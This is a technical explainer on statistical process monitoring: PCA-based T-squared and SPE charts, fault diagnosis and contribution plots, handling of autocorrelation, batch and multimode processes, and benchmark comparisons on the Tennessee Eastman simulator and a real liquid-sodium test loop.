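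Once engineers have identified a faulty sensor, they can replace its reading with an estimate from the others and continue monitoring. Lieftucht, Kruger and Irwin (2004), in *Improved Diagnosis of Sensor Faults Using Multivariate Statistics*, warn that the substitution changes the covariances, so the model and its limits need recalculating. In their simulation with ten sensors, T-squared continued to indicate a fault after they had reconstructed the sensor correctly. The old limit for the SPE was now too high, so it could miss real faults.

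### Splitting T-squared into independent parts

Mason, Tracy and Young (1995) start from the full T-squared and split it into independent parts. For two standardised readings a and b with correlation r, the split is

T² = a² + (b − ra)² / (1 − r²)

The first term measures how unusual the first reading is by itself. The second measures how far the second reading is from the value that a regression on the first predicts. If the means and covariances are known, each term has a 99% limit of 6.6.

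At Q, the first term is 2.25 and the second is (−1.5 − 1.35)²/0.19 = 42.75, for a total of 45. The first reading is ordinary, but the second is far from the value the first predicts. At R, where both thermometers read 4, the terms are 16 and 0.8, so the readings are extreme but agree. The decomposition therefore shows what kind of departure occurred.

It doesn't show which thermometer is wrong at Q. If the engineer begins with the second reading instead, the terms are again 2.25 and 42.75. With more variables there are many more orders. Agog, Dikko and Asiribo, in *Determining out-of-control variable(s) in a multivariate quality control chart*, list all 24 orders for four variables. Many terms recur in different orders, but ten variables still have 5,120 distinct terms. The method also needs a covariance matrix that has an inverse, and in many large plants the matrix doesn't have one.

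No formula could trace Q to one thermometer from these two readings alone. The water may be warm, with the second thermometer reading three units too low, or cool, with the first reading three units too high. Warm and cool water are equally common, so the readings give no reason to prefer either explanation.

We could identify the cause of the alarm if a third thermometer on the pipe also read 1.5. The table covers the case where all three thermometers have pairwise correlations of 0.9 and the model keeps one component.

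| Method | Q, two thermometers | Three thermometers reading 1.5, −1.5 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the SPE | 2.25, 2.25 | 1, 4, 1 |
| Reconstruction-based contribution to the SPE | 4.5, 4.5 | 1.5, 6, 1.5 |
| T-squared term for each reading, given the others | 42.75, 42.75 | 15, 58, 15 |

All three methods now give the second thermometer the highest value. The healthy thermometers' T-squared terms are also well above 6.6, because the regression predicts each healthy reading partly from the faulty one. An operator who investigated every variable over its limit would check all three thermometers.

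Earlier readings can help too. If both thermometers read 1.5 a minute ago and the second then fell suddenly to −1.5, the second is the more likely cause of the alarm.

### Comparing each reading with its own mean

A simpler approach is to detect the fault with the multivariate charts and then look for the readings furthest from their means. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues compared this approach with three types of contribution in a simulation with six sensors. For small errors in a single sensor, reconstruction-based contributions to the SPE did best. When two sensors had errors of the same size, the simpler approach was more accurate overall, and squared residuals identified the faulty pair in at most 7% of cases. Keeping too many or too few components could also make the contributions less accurate.

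They recommend the simple comparison unless the components have a clear physical meaning, as with the glass melter's first component, which follows the glass level. When they do, an engineer can look for the score that has moved and investigate the part of the process it represents.

Fuentes-García and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from simulated data sets with 10, 100 and 1,000 variables. They altered one to three variables until one of the statistics reached twice its limit, then compared the average contribution of the altered variables with that of the rest. Squaring each standardised reading usually separated the two groups at least as well as the multivariate methods. The main exception was the SPE with 100 variables, where ordinary and reconstruction-based contributions did better.

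Both studies created faults by changing the faulty sensors' own readings, usually moving them away from their means. Simply comparing each reading with its mean can fail when a sensor stops responding. Suppose the water is hot and three thermometers read 2.4, 2.4 and 0, because the third is stuck at its mean. The two working thermometers are furthest from their means, but the stuck one contributes two thirds of the SPE. It therefore helps to check both the contributions and the raw readings.

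Liu (2012), in *Fault diagnosis using contribution plots without smearing effect on non-faulty variables*, used missing-data methods to derive a contribution plot that avoids smearing a fault onto healthy variables. This method also cannot identify which of the two readings caused a Q alarm, because treating either one as missing leaves a single ordinary reading.

### From variables to a physical cause

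Even if a method identifies the right variable, that variable may only be responding to the fault. For example, if a controller compensates for a fouled heat exchanger, the valve position may have the largest contribution even though the valve is working properly. PCA describes correlations between variables, so it can't show which variable caused the others to change.

Recent work tries to fill this gap with Shapley values and causal graphs. Shapley values come from game theory and divide a result among its inputs by averaging each input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. Applying them to T-squared at Q averages the two orders of the Mason–Tracy–Young decomposition and gives each thermometer 22.5, so the two are still tied.

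dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling (2025), in *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*, used both techniques on the Tennessee Eastman process. They trained classifiers to recognise faults, which requires labelled examples of faults, and ranked the 52 variables by their Shapley values. A neural network using only the top ten was as accurate as one using all 52, at 87.2%. Its balanced accuracy, which gives normal and faulty samples equal weight, rose from 65.0% to 71.1%.

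Dos Santos and colleagues then used five algorithms to infer graphs of cause and effect among the ten variables from data. Variables from the cooling systems and the stripper, a separation unit, were prominent in all five graphs. But the graphs differed on where the chain of causes begins, which is what an operator most needs to know. One started from the liquid flow leaving the stripper, another from the reactor's cooling water flow. Each algorithm also produced one graph for the whole data set instead of tracing a particular alarm, and dos Santos and colleagues say the computation is too demanding for real-time use.

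A graph of the recorded variables also cannot include a cause that no sensor measures. One of the simulated faults is a sudden change in the temperature of the water entering the reactor's cooling system. The 52 variables include the water's flow and outlet temperature, but not its inlet temperature. A diagnosis from these data can at best direct the operator to the cooling system, where someone still has to measure the temperature of the incoming water.

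## What if the process changes over time or has several normal modes?

The basic method assumes that normal operation has one fixed mean and covariance, that the variables are linearly related, and that each sample is independent of the one before. Few plants meet all these conditions. Equipment wears, plants switch products, and water that is warm now will probably still be warm in 30 seconds. Depending on which assumption fails, the charts raise false alarms or miss faults.

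### Readings that resemble earlier ones

Autocorrelation is the correlation between a variable's readings and its own earlier readings. It is usually strong in temperatures, because a pipe full of water heats and cools slowly. Autocorrelation bunches false alarms together, even if it leaves their overall rate unchanged. Suppose successive scores of the two thermometers have a correlation of 0.9. T-squared with a 1% limit still raises a false alarm on 1% of normal samples in the long run, but after one false alarm the next sample has about a 50% chance of raising another. At one sample every 30 seconds, three false alarms in a row happen about three times a day, compared with about once a year without autocorrelation.

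Autocorrelated reference data also contain less information than the same number of independent observations. If successive scores have a correlation of 0.9, then 1,000 of them estimate the mean only as accurately as about 53 independent scores.

*Impact of autocorrelation on principal components and their use* (2015) reports that autocorrelation can also lower the false-alarm rate of PCA charts and delay their response to a shift. This happens especially when the autocorrelation is negative, meaning that high readings tend to follow low ones. The effect was small for larger shifts.

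Vanhatalo and Kulahci (2015) describe two general remedies. One is to adjust the limits, and the other is to fit a time-series model that predicts each reading from earlier ones and chart the prediction errors. These errors are closer to independent, but a lasting shift soon fades from them. If the correlation between successive readings is 0.9, a sudden, lasting rise of one standard deviation appears in full in the first prediction error but at only a tenth of its size in later ones, because the model then predicts from readings that have already risen.

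Dynamic PCA takes a different approach and treats the relation between past and present as part of the correlation structure. Each observation includes the current readings and one or more sets of earlier ones, called lagged readings:

x = (a now, b now, a one sample ago, b one sample ago, …)

The engineer then fits PCA and calculates T-squared and the SPE as before. For example, suppose successive readings from a single thermometer have a correlation of 0.9. The pair (reading now, reading 30 seconds ago) has the same ellipse as the two thermometers had. At P, the reading is 1.5 both times. At Q, it has jumped from −1.5 to 1.5 in 30 seconds. Both readings would be within the limits on a chart of single readings, but the SPE of the pair would be above its limit.

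Lagged readings can also represent delays, such as the time hot water takes to reach a sensor further along the pipe. MacGregor and Kourti suggest shifting the data in time when such a delay is known. Dynamic PCA requires a larger model. With two lags, 52 sensors become 156 variables, which need more reference data, and one bad reading also affects the next two observations. The scores usually remain autocorrelated, so false alarms still come in groups.

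### Accumulating evidence of small shifts

T-squared and the SPE judge each sample separately, so a small lasting shift can go unnoticed for a long time. Averaging a fixed number of samples helps, as an earlier example showed. The multivariate exponentially weighted moving average (MEWMA) chart instead uses all past samples but gives recent ones more weight:

zᵢ = r xᵢ + (1 − r) zᵢ₋₁, with an alarm when zᵢ′ S_z⁻¹ zᵢ > h

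- xᵢ is the latest observation, measured from the mean.
- r is the weight of the latest observation, between 0 and 1. A smaller r gives more smoothing.
- S_z is the covariance of z, which settles at r/(2 − r) times the covariance of x if samples are independent.
- h is the limit, set to give a chosen average run length in normal operation.

With r = 1, this is an ordinary T-squared chart. The table shows both charts applied to the thermometers' single score, with limits that give an average of one false alarm per 500 independent samples.

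| Water temperature | Average samples to an alarm, T-squared | Average samples to an alarm, MEWMA with r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 500 | 500 |
| About 1 °C too hot | 201 | 31 |
| About 2 °C too hot | 55 | 10 |
| About 8 °C too hot | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The moving average detects small shifts much sooner than the ordinary chart but large ones slightly later, so it makes sense to run both.

Multivariate CUSUM charts have similar properties. MacGregor and Kourti describe a version by Crosier that adds each new departure, including its direction, to a running total and then shrinks the total by a fixed allowance. Normal departures in different directions mostly cancel out, and the allowance removes what is left. But a lasting shift keeps adding to the total until the total crosses the limit.

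Autocorrelation can cause false alarms on both MEWMA and CUSUM charts, because a run of warm readings looks like a small lasting shift. If successive scores have a correlation of 0.9 and the engineer sets the MEWMA limit as if they were independent, about 36% of normal samples exceed it. The CUSUM charts on the model reactor loop had a similar problem when each sensor's average drifted from day to day.

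### Batches that follow a trajectory

A batch process has no steady state. The reactor fills, heats up, runs the reaction and empties, so the right temperature depends on the time since the start. Nomikos and MacGregor therefore treat a whole batch as one observation. Their DuPont reference data form a block of 36 batches by 10 variables by 100 time points. They unfold this block into a table with one row per batch and 1,000 columns, one for each variable at each time.

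Centring the columns then subtracts each variable's average trajectory. This removes most of the curvature and change over time, leaving each batch's deviations from the usual course. PCA on these deviations, called multiway PCA, captures relations between variables and between different times in a batch. In the DuPont data, the first component mainly described the stage in which solvent boils off, and the second the polymerisation.

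To monitor a batch while it runs, the engineer needs values for columns that do not exist yet. Nomikos and MacGregor compare three ways to fill them in:

1. Assume that the rest of the batch will follow the average trajectory.
2. Assume that the current deviations will last until the end.
3. Find the scores that best fit the readings so far, and let the model predict the rest.

The table uses an example with one variable measured at 100 time points and a one-component model that weights them all equally. It gives the score halfway through a batch as a share of the final score of a batch that is one standard deviation too high throughout.

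| Assumption about the rest of the batch | Reading too high since the start | Only the latest reading too high |
|---|---|---|
| Average trajectory | 50% | 1% |
| Current deviation lasts | 100% | 51% |
| Best fit to readings so far | 100% | 2% |

The first method makes the scores slow to respond, especially early in the batch, though the SPE detects problems quickly. The second makes the scores respond sooner but the SPE less sensitive, and Nomikos and MacGregor found that it worked well in most cases. They prefer the third once about 10% of the batch is complete. Before that, it can produce large scores for no clear reason. With all three methods, they calculate the SPE from the latest readings only, so that it reflects what is happening now.

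One DuPont batch illustrates why the latest readings matter. Two temperatures in the heating system and two pressures left their usual course at about point 57 and returned at about point 67. The SPE clearly signalled the problem between points 57 and 65. The scores responded slowly because the readings normally vary little in that period and so had small loadings. The product was barely acceptable, even though the readings had returned to normal.

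MacGregor and Kourti tested the method on another industrial polymerisation reactor, using data from 25 batches. The plant had recorded ten variables at 90 points in each batch, and 83 of those points remained after alignment. It measured four properties of the polymer, but the results arrived several hours after production. Two batches were bad. One had an unusually low value for the first property, and the other had unusually high values for the remaining three.

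MacGregor and Kourti first fitted a model to all 25 batches to see whether the process data contained any sign of the problems. The two bad batches lay outside the main cluster, each on a different component. They then built a reference model from the 23 good batches and replayed the bad ones as if they were running live. For the batch with three high values, almost every SPE value was above the 95% limit, and T-squared crossed its limit after 15 time points. The other bad batch also crossed both limits early in its run. An operator could have tried to correct these batches, or at least kept the product separate from good material. But two bad batches are too few to give a good estimate of how often the method would detect others.

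Multiway PCA requires batches that are comparable and of equal length. If reactions take different times, Nomikos and MacGregor suggest replacing clock time with a measurement that always rises from the same start to the same end, such as the share of raw material converted. The method also depends on what the sensors measure. At another plant, it missed a problem with the product's surface because no sensor measured anything related to surface chemistry.

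### Several products, several normal modes

Many continuous plants have several normal modes, each with its own mean and covariance. Engineers can often find them by plotting the scores. MacGregor and Kourti describe 350 hours of data from a mineral processing plant, in which the scores formed three clusters for different operating conditions. One cluster came from periods with little copper in the feed.

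A model of one mode raises false alarms in the others. Pooling the data from all modes reduces these alarms, but the pooled model can miss faults that fall between the modes. Suppose the pipe carries water at 50 °C for one product and 70 °C for another, with a standard deviation of 2 °C in each case. If the plant makes both equally often, the pooled mean is 60 °C and the pooled standard deviation is about 10 °C. Water at 60 °C is wrong for both products, but its T-squared is 0 because it lies at the centre of the model. With a 1% limit on T-squared, any temperature from about 34 to 86 °C passes. The SPE still detects a disagreement between the thermometers, provided their relation is the same for both products.

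Islam and Carden (2026), in *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied this problem on an extended version of the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. The plant had three modes, making two products in ratios of 50/50, 90/10 and 10/90. They trained one autoencoder on all three modes together and three others on one mode each. On 28 types of fault, the separate models had a higher average AUROC than the shared model (0.72 versus 0.68) and a higher F1 score (0.53 versus 0.46), which combines the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of faulty samples detected.

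The difference was larger when Islam and Carden switched the plant to another mode without signaling the change to the monitoring system. The model for the original mode detected every switch. The pooled model did worst on one transition, detecting the switch in only two of nine runs.

The result of this second test is due more to missing information than to sensitivity. The pooled model was trained to treat the new mode as normal, so it correctly classified it that way. The separate models could flag the new mode only because the system had a label for the mode the plant was supposed to be in. A wrong label would make normal operation look like a fault. The smaller gain on ordinary faults is a better guide to what separate models add.

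Separate models also require data from every mode, but a plant may encounter its modes one at a time over months or years. If engineers refit a single PCA model whenever a new mode appears, it fits that mode but no longer fits the earlier ones. Zhang, Zhou and Chen (2020), in *Monitoring multimode processes*, address this with elastic weight consolidation, a technique from neural network research. When they fit PCA to a new mode, they penalize changes to the old loadings, most heavily for the loadings that mattered most in earlier modes. The method reduces to ordinary PCA when the penalty is zero and barely changes the old model when the penalty is very large.

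They tested the method on simulated data with eight variables and on a coal mill at a power station in Zhoushan, China. In each test, the model learned two modes in turn, and then the first mode or a similar one appeared.

| Test | False alarms, ordinary PCA | False alarms, modified PCA | Faulty samples detected, modified PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, constant error in one variable | 44% | 2.5% | 100% |
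| Coal mill, air leak | 91% | 0% | 98.4% |
| Coal mill, vibration in the separator | 23% | 0% | 88.6% |

The modified model stores no data from earlier modes. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the means and variances from normal data each time the mode changed, so the model had to retain only the directions of the components. They warn that the model works poorly if a new mode is completely different from the earlier ones. *Self-learning sparse PCA for multimode process monitoring* (Zhang, Zhou and Chen, 2021) describes a later version that sets many loadings to zero, which makes each component easier to interpret. This version assumes that mode changes are quick and that their timing is known.

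### Curved relations

A linear model is often good enough near one operating point. In the earlier example, the pressure drop in a pipe grows with the square of the flow. If the flow stays within 5% of its usual value, a straight line predicts the pressure drop to within about 0.25% of the usual drop. At twice the usual flow, the line predicts three times the usual drop, but the true figure is four times. MacGregor and Kourti consider linear models sufficient for most monitoring around an operating point, but recommend considering nonlinear models for predicting product quality over a wide range of conditions.

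Kernel PCA represents curves by applying PCA to many nonlinear functions of the readings, called features. If one feature is the square of the flow, for instance, its relation to the pressure drop is a straight line. A kernel function makes it unnecessary to calculate the features themselves, because it gives the similarity between any two observations directly. A common choice is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

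Here ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between observations x and y, and σ is the distance over which similarity fades. If σ is too small, each reference observation resembles only itself, so new normal observations look unfamiliar. If σ is very large, the method behaves much like ordinary PCA.

T-squared is still computed from the scores on the retained components, and the SPE is still the squared distance between an observation and its reconstruction, but measured in feature space. With the kernel above, both statistics level off for extreme observations. When an observation is far from all the reference data, its similarity to every reference observation is close to zero, so its scores approach the same fixed values whatever the fault. T-squared may then be below its limit, and the engineer has to rely on the SPE, which approaches its maximum.

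Duma and colleagues point out that kernel PCA is slow on large data sets and makes it harder to trace an alarm to particular variables. With 10,000 reference observations, the table of similarities between them has 100 million entries. They automatically choose the kernel settings that best separate normal samples from faulty ones, so their method needs examples of faults.

An autoencoder can also model curved relations. It compresses the readings into a shorter list of numbers, called the code, and its squared reconstruction error replaces the SPE. Engineers can calculate T-squared from the code, using the mean and covariance of the reference data's codes.

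A flexible model may reconstruct abnormal readings well, which keeps the SPE low. With PCA, a large enough fault must raise the SPE unless it lies entirely within the principal subspace. This isn't guaranteed with an autoencoder, because training reduces its error on the reference data but does nothing to keep the error high elsewhere. For the two thermometers, a sufficiently flexible curve could pass through the normal readings along the diagonal and then bend back close to Q. If the code is as long as the list of readings, the network can learn to copy its input, as PCA does when it retains every component. Islam and Carden compressed 52 readings into 32 numbers to prevent this. Engineers can check for the problem by altering the model's input, such as by shifting one sensor's value by several standard deviations, and measuring how much the error rises.

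### Slow change and the updating dilemma

Even a plant with one product changes as catalysts age and heat exchangers gather deposits. A fixed model will eventually raise alarms on normal operation. Recursive PCA avoids this by updating the model as data arrive, starting with the mean:

new mean = (1 − w) × old mean + w × latest observation

A similar rule updates the covariance, and the engineer recalculates the components and limits from it. A larger weight w makes the model adapt faster. Zhang and colleagues consider such methods suitable for slow changes. In their simulation, which switched abruptly between modes, recursive PCA raised false alarms on nearly every normal sample.

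A model that adapts to wear can also adapt to a slow fault. Suppose that one of the two thermometers begins to drift upwards by 0.004 °C per sample, or about half a degree an hour. After about six hours the error reaches 3 °C, and with a fixed model the SPE then detects it on 78% of samples. If the model instead updates its mean with w = 0.01, the mean follows the drift and never falls more than about 0.4 °C behind. After a day, the thermometer reads 11.5 °C too high, but the SPE raises an alarm on only about 1.8% of samples, compared with 1% in normal operation. A learning agent has the further problem that its own policy creates some of the correlations in its data and changes them as it learns.

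The simplest safeguard is to update only with samples that are within both limits. This keeps sudden faults out of the model but does little against slow ones, because about 97% of the drifting thermometer's samples would qualify. It can also prevent a necessary update, because a harmless change that puts every sample outside the limits leaves no data to update with.

A delay works better against drift. If the model learns only from samples at least a day old, the thermometer in the example will drift by 11.5 °C before its faulty readings can influence the mean, and the SPE will detect the error long before then. The delay also gives the laboratory time to confirm that the product was good. But the model also adapts later to harmless changes, and a slow enough drift can still go undetected.

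Engineers can also keep the original model and limit how far the updated one may move from it. Once the total change reaches that limit, someone has to inspect the plant before updating continues. Another option is to restrict which parts of the model can change. For example, an engineer might let the mean move along the diagonal where the thermometers agree but not along the one where they disagree. The model could then follow a gradual change in water temperature and still detect a drifting sensor. But it would also adapt to slow overheating, so the plant would need a separate fixed limit on temperature.

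Some model updates should follow a known event rather than the readings. Nomikos and MacGregor build a new model whenever something in the process changes. At the Zhoushan coal mill, the station's coal plan is available in advance, and the settings for outlet temperature and separator speed change sharply when the type of coal does. Zhang and colleagues use this information to recognise a new mode, then calculate its mean and variance from the first stable readings. They assume the mill is working normally at that point. If a fault is already present when the coal changes, the new model will include it as part of normal operation.

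## How well have the two statistics worked in tests and in use?

Most published tests of T-squared and the SPE use the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant from several earlier examples. Downs and Vogel published it in 1993 and based it on a real industrial process. A reactor turns four gases into two liquid products, and a condenser, separator, compressor and stripper treat its output. The simulator records 52 variables: 22 continuous measurements such as pressures and temperatures, 19 chemical compositions from slower analysers, and 11 valve positions and flow settings.

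Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, used a version of the data with 20 types of fault. Each type has 500 runs of 48 hours, sampled every three minutes. The fault begins after eight hours, so each run has 160 normal samples followed by 800 faulty ones. Some faults are sudden changes in the feeds or the cooling water, and others are random fluctuations, sticking valves or a slow drift in the reaction. The nature of the last five types is undisclosed.

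### Results fault by fault

Chiang, Russell and Braatz (2001) published a standard comparison of the two statistics in their textbook *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Industrial Systems*. To make the charts comparable, they set each limit at the tenth highest value in a normal run of 960 samples, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The table shows the share of faulty samples that each statistic detected.

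| Fault | What changes | T-squared | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feed composition, step | 99% | 100% |
| 2 | Feed composition, step | 98% | 99% |
| 3 | Temperature of feed D, step | 0% | 1% |
| 4 | Reactor cooling-water temperature, step | 4% | 96% |
| 5 | Condenser cooling-water temperature, step | 23% | 25% |
| 6 | Loss of feed A | 99% | 100% |
| 7 | Pressure loss in feed C | 92% | 100% |
| 8 | Feed composition, random | 97% | 98% |
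| 9 | Temperature of feed D, random | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | Temperature of feed C, random | 33% | 34% |
| 11 | Reactor cooling-water temperature, random | 21% | 64% |
| 12 | Condenser cooling-water temperature, random | 97% | 98% |
| 13 | Reaction kinetics, slow drift | 94% | 96% |
| 14 | Reactor cooling-water valve, sticking | 84% | 100% |
| 15 | Condenser cooling-water valve, sticking | 1% | 3% |
| 16 | Undisclosed | 17% | 25% |
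| 17 | Undisclosed | 74% | 89% |
| 18 | Undisclosed | 89% | 90% |
| 19 | Undisclosed | 0% | 13% |
| 20 | Undisclosed | 30% | 45% |

The SPE did at least as well as T-squared on every fault. It detected 64% of faulty samples on average, compared with 53% for T-squared. For nine of the 20 faults, both statistics detected more than 80% of the samples.

The gap was widest on fault 4, where the water entering the reactor's cooling system suddenly becomes warmer. A controller increases the water's flow, which returns the reactor to its target temperature. The flow stays higher, while the other variables hardly change. This breaks the usual relation between the flow and the rest of the plant, so the fault appears mainly in the residual.

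Fault 5 is a similar change at the condenser, but the controllers return most variables to normal after about ten hours. Both statistics exceed their limits at first and then drop back below them, although the water is still at the wrong temperature. Because the fault lasts 40 hours, they detect it in only about 25% of samples. Canonical variate analysis, which models how the process's state changes over time, detected fault 5 in every sample.

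Faults 3, 9 and 15 barely change the mean or variance of any recorded variable. Chiang and colleagues tested seven statistics from three methods, and none detected more than 10% of the samples for any of these faults. Ammar Khodja and colleagues write that researchers widely regard these faults as undetectable, and that most comparisons leave them out.

### Can any method detect the "undetectable" faults?

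Tas and del Castillo (2025), in *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning*, detected small versions of faults 3 and 9. They ran ten copies of a revised simulator together, which gave 300 variables, and introduced each fault into only one copy. Their main method fits a curved surface, or manifold, to normal data and charts each new observation's distance from it, much as the SPE measures distance from a flat surface. They compared it with charts of 22 coordinates produced by different methods, including PCA, whose coordinates explained about 80% of the variance, and neighbourhood preserving embedding, which tries to preserve each observation's relation to its nearest neighbours.

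All the charts had a false-alarm rate of about 5%, or one false alarm every 20 samples on average. The table gives the average number of samples until an alarm for the larger of the two fault sizes.

| Condition | Distance from fitted surface | Neighbourhood preserving embedding | PCA scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 21.0 | 19.2 | 20.4 |
| Fault 3 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 19.9 |
| Fault 4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 19.9 |
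| Fault 9 | 10.7 | 9.8 | 19.8 |

The PCA chart took as long to raise an alarm during each of the three faults as in normal operation, so it detected none of them. Tas and del Castillo attribute this to the plant's feedback controllers, which probably make the relations between variables curved. But neighbourhood preserving embedding, which like PCA calculates each coordinate as a weighted sum of the readings, detected all three faults. The choice of directions therefore mattered, not only the ability to represent a curve.

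The PCA chart also monitored only the scores, with no SPE chart to detect faults outside the 22 retained directions. Omitting the SPE can greatly reduce detection. For fault 4, Chiang and colleagues found that T-squared on the scores detected 4% of samples and the SPE detected 96%. The experiment with the PCA chart is good evidence against monitoring the scores alone, but it did not test the usual pair of charts.

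It shows that the recorded variables can contain evidence of these faults, and that "undetectable" describes the results of particular methods on particular data. It does not show that fault 3 would be as easy to detect in the original data, because Tas and del Castillo modified the simulator and filtered the scores to remove their dependence on earlier values before charting them.

### Comparisons with newer models

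Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, tested five detectors on the Tennessee Eastman data. The first and simplest set separate limits for each sensor at three standard deviations. The second and third, a multi-scale version of PCA and an autoencoder, raised alarms when their reconstruction errors were too large. The fourth used linear regressions, each predicting one variable from all the others, and the fifth was a neural network that analyses sequences of readings. The table shows the accuracy of the first four methods on some of the faults, measured as the share of all samples classified correctly.

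| Fault | Separate limits | PCA | Autoencoder | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 85% | 86% | 100% |
| 5 | 41% | 16% | 66% | 100% |
| 10 | 49% | 19% | 19% | 66% |
| 19 | 42% | 9% | 10% | 69% |

Separate limits for each sensor were more accurate than PCA on all 17 faults in the comparison, which excluded faults 3, 9 and 15. The two methods may not have had the same false-alarm rate, so this result does not necessarily count against joint monitoring. If 52 sensors were independent and normally distributed, limits at three standard deviations would give a false alarm on about 13% of normal samples. The extra alarms would also catch more faulty samples, though probably not enough to explain the whole difference on fault 19.

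Accuracy is also hard to interpret when five sixths of the samples are faulty, as in the usual test run. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 17% accurate, and one that always did would be 83% accurate. PCA's 16% on fault 5 is no better than never raising an alarm, and its 85% on fault 4 is only slightly better than always raising one. Without each method's false-alarm rate, we cannot tell how many of the errors on fault 4 were missed faults.

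The regressions did best on most of the faults, although they model only linear relations. Like the terms in Mason, Tracy and Young's decomposition of T-squared, they can reveal small departures in low-variance directions that the unweighted SPE tends to miss. The near-perfect result on fault 5 suggests that the data clearly showed the fault and that PCA's reconstruction error did not detect it.

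More complex models can also miss easy faults. In their other study, Ammar Khodja and colleagues trained a graph neural network, which learns connections between sensors, and scored observations by its reconstruction error. Its average AUROC over the 20 faults was 0.77. On fault 4 it was 0.515, close to guessing, although the SPE detects that fault on nearly every sample. One probable reason is that they subtracted the average of each 50-sample window to make the model less sensitive to absolute levels. Once a step change has lasted a whole window, this subtraction removes it. The network scored much better on random fluctuations, with an AUROC of at least 0.88 on faults 8, 10, 11 and 12.

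### Why published rates are hard to compare

Some of the differences between published results come from the choice of faults. Leaving out faults 3, 9 and 15 raises the SPE's average detection rate in Chiang and colleagues' study from 64% to 75%. Removing the same faults raises the graph network's average AUROC from 0.77 to 0.82. Ammar Khodja and colleagues add that studies divide the data differently between training and testing, and that some score single samples while others score whole windows.

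The false-alarm rate has an even larger effect, as the earlier example with water 2 °C too hot shows for T-squared on the scores.

| False-alarm rate | Samples on which T-squared detects the hot water |
|---|---|
| 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% |

Two papers may therefore report detection rates of 18% and 1.2% for the same chart on the same fault. AUROC avoids choosing a limit by averaging over all of them, but most of those limits would give far more false alarms than an operator could investigate.

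Researchers also count detections in different ways. Suppose a fault lasts 40 hours. One chart raises an alarm immediately but drops below its limit after ten hours, while another first raises an alarm after ten hours and stays above its limit until the end. The first has a detection rate of 25% and the second 75%, but an operator would usually prefer the first. Tas and del Castillo recommend reporting the average number of samples until the first alarm rather than the detection rate, after adjusting every method so that this average is the same in normal operation.

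They also criticise testing a method on a single run of the simulator, because the result may depend on the noise in that run. Many studies ignore autocorrelation, and doing so can make the false-alarm rate look lower than it is. Others combine a T-squared chart with an SPE chart without adjusting the limits for the extra false alarms that two charts produce.

### From the simulator to real plants

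Results tend to be worse on real plants than on simulators. Hartung and co-authors tested 30 anomaly detectors (26 deep neural networks and four classical methods) on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and two pilot plants that ran continuously. They prepared the data, chose the models and measured performance in the same way for every test. As Blakely summarises the results, average scores on the real plants were far below those commonly published for the simulator. No method was consistently best, and the rankings changed with both the fault and the performance measure.

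The benchmark used F1 scores and the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are genuine against the share of faults detected. Neither measure shows how a detector performs at a false-alarm rate that a plant could accept. To measure this, Blakely, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, compared 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on a real liquid-sodium test loop with 143 data channels. For the main results, each detector was limited to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day.

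The faults were simulated cyberattacks, which Blakely created by altering recordings of normal operation, using the same procedure for both plants. In the main test, the altered values could go well beyond a channel's usual values but not outside its permitted range. Simple range alarms on the real loop detected a median of only 6% of the altered samples, even though their false-alarm rate was as high as 4%.

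The classical group contained T-squared, PCA reconstruction, a tree-based method called an isolation forest, and change-point detection, which looks for sudden changes in the readings. The neural group contained an autoencoder and a network that forecasts the next readings. The table shows the share of altered samples that the best method in each group detected for five of the disturbances.

| Disturbance | Classical, real loop | Neural, real loop | Classical, simulator | Neural, simulator |
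|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting sensors | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Growing sensor noise | 100% | 0% | 100% | 79% |
| Linked readings shifted together | 100% | 2% | 100% | 41% |
| Oscillating flow readings | 6% | 1% | 100% | 34% |
| Replayed earlier readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At least one classical detector found essentially every altered sample for seven of the nine disturbances tested on the real loop. No neural detector found more than 12% of them there. These figures overstate the detection rate a plant would get from any one chart, because the best detector can differ between disturbances and the classical group has twice as many detectors as the neural group.

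The separate results for T-squared and PCA come from a disturbance that held sensors at physically impossible values. PCA reconstruction had an AUROC of 1.0000, T-squared 0.9918 and the autoencoder 0.9652. An AUROC of 0.99 does not guarantee good detection with a strict limit. If the scores of normal and altered samples followed bell curves of equal width, T-squared's 0.9918 would correspond to detecting about 62% of altered samples at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. Unlike an ordinary SPE chart, the PCA detector standardised the sensors' residuals and averaged the 30 largest, so one noisy sensor could not dominate the result.

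Change-point detection had an AUROC of about 0.44 on the same disturbance, worse than guessing. A stuck sensor's readings change less than a healthy one's, so this method scores them as especially normal. T-squared and PCA compare the level of each reading with the reference data, so they easily detect a sensor stuck at a value far from the mean.

### What the real loop's detectors missed

Every group of detectors missed the replayed readings on both plants. This limitation is serious but expected, because replayed readings come from normal operation and so have ordinary values and the usual relations between them. T-squared and the SPE do not take into account when the sensors recorded the readings. If an attacker replaces only some of the readings, their relation to the others could change, but in a plant that runs steadily the old and new readings may be almost the same.

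The oscillating flow readings show the difference between a simulator and a real plant more clearly. Part of the difference arose because the disturbances were typically only about a twelfth as large, relative to normal variation, on the real loop as on the simulator. Blakely therefore also compared cases of similar strength. With an oscillation of 0.41 standard deviations on the real loop, PCA reconstruction did best but detected only 12% of the altered samples. With an oscillation of 0.47 standard deviations on the simulator, the best detector found all of them.

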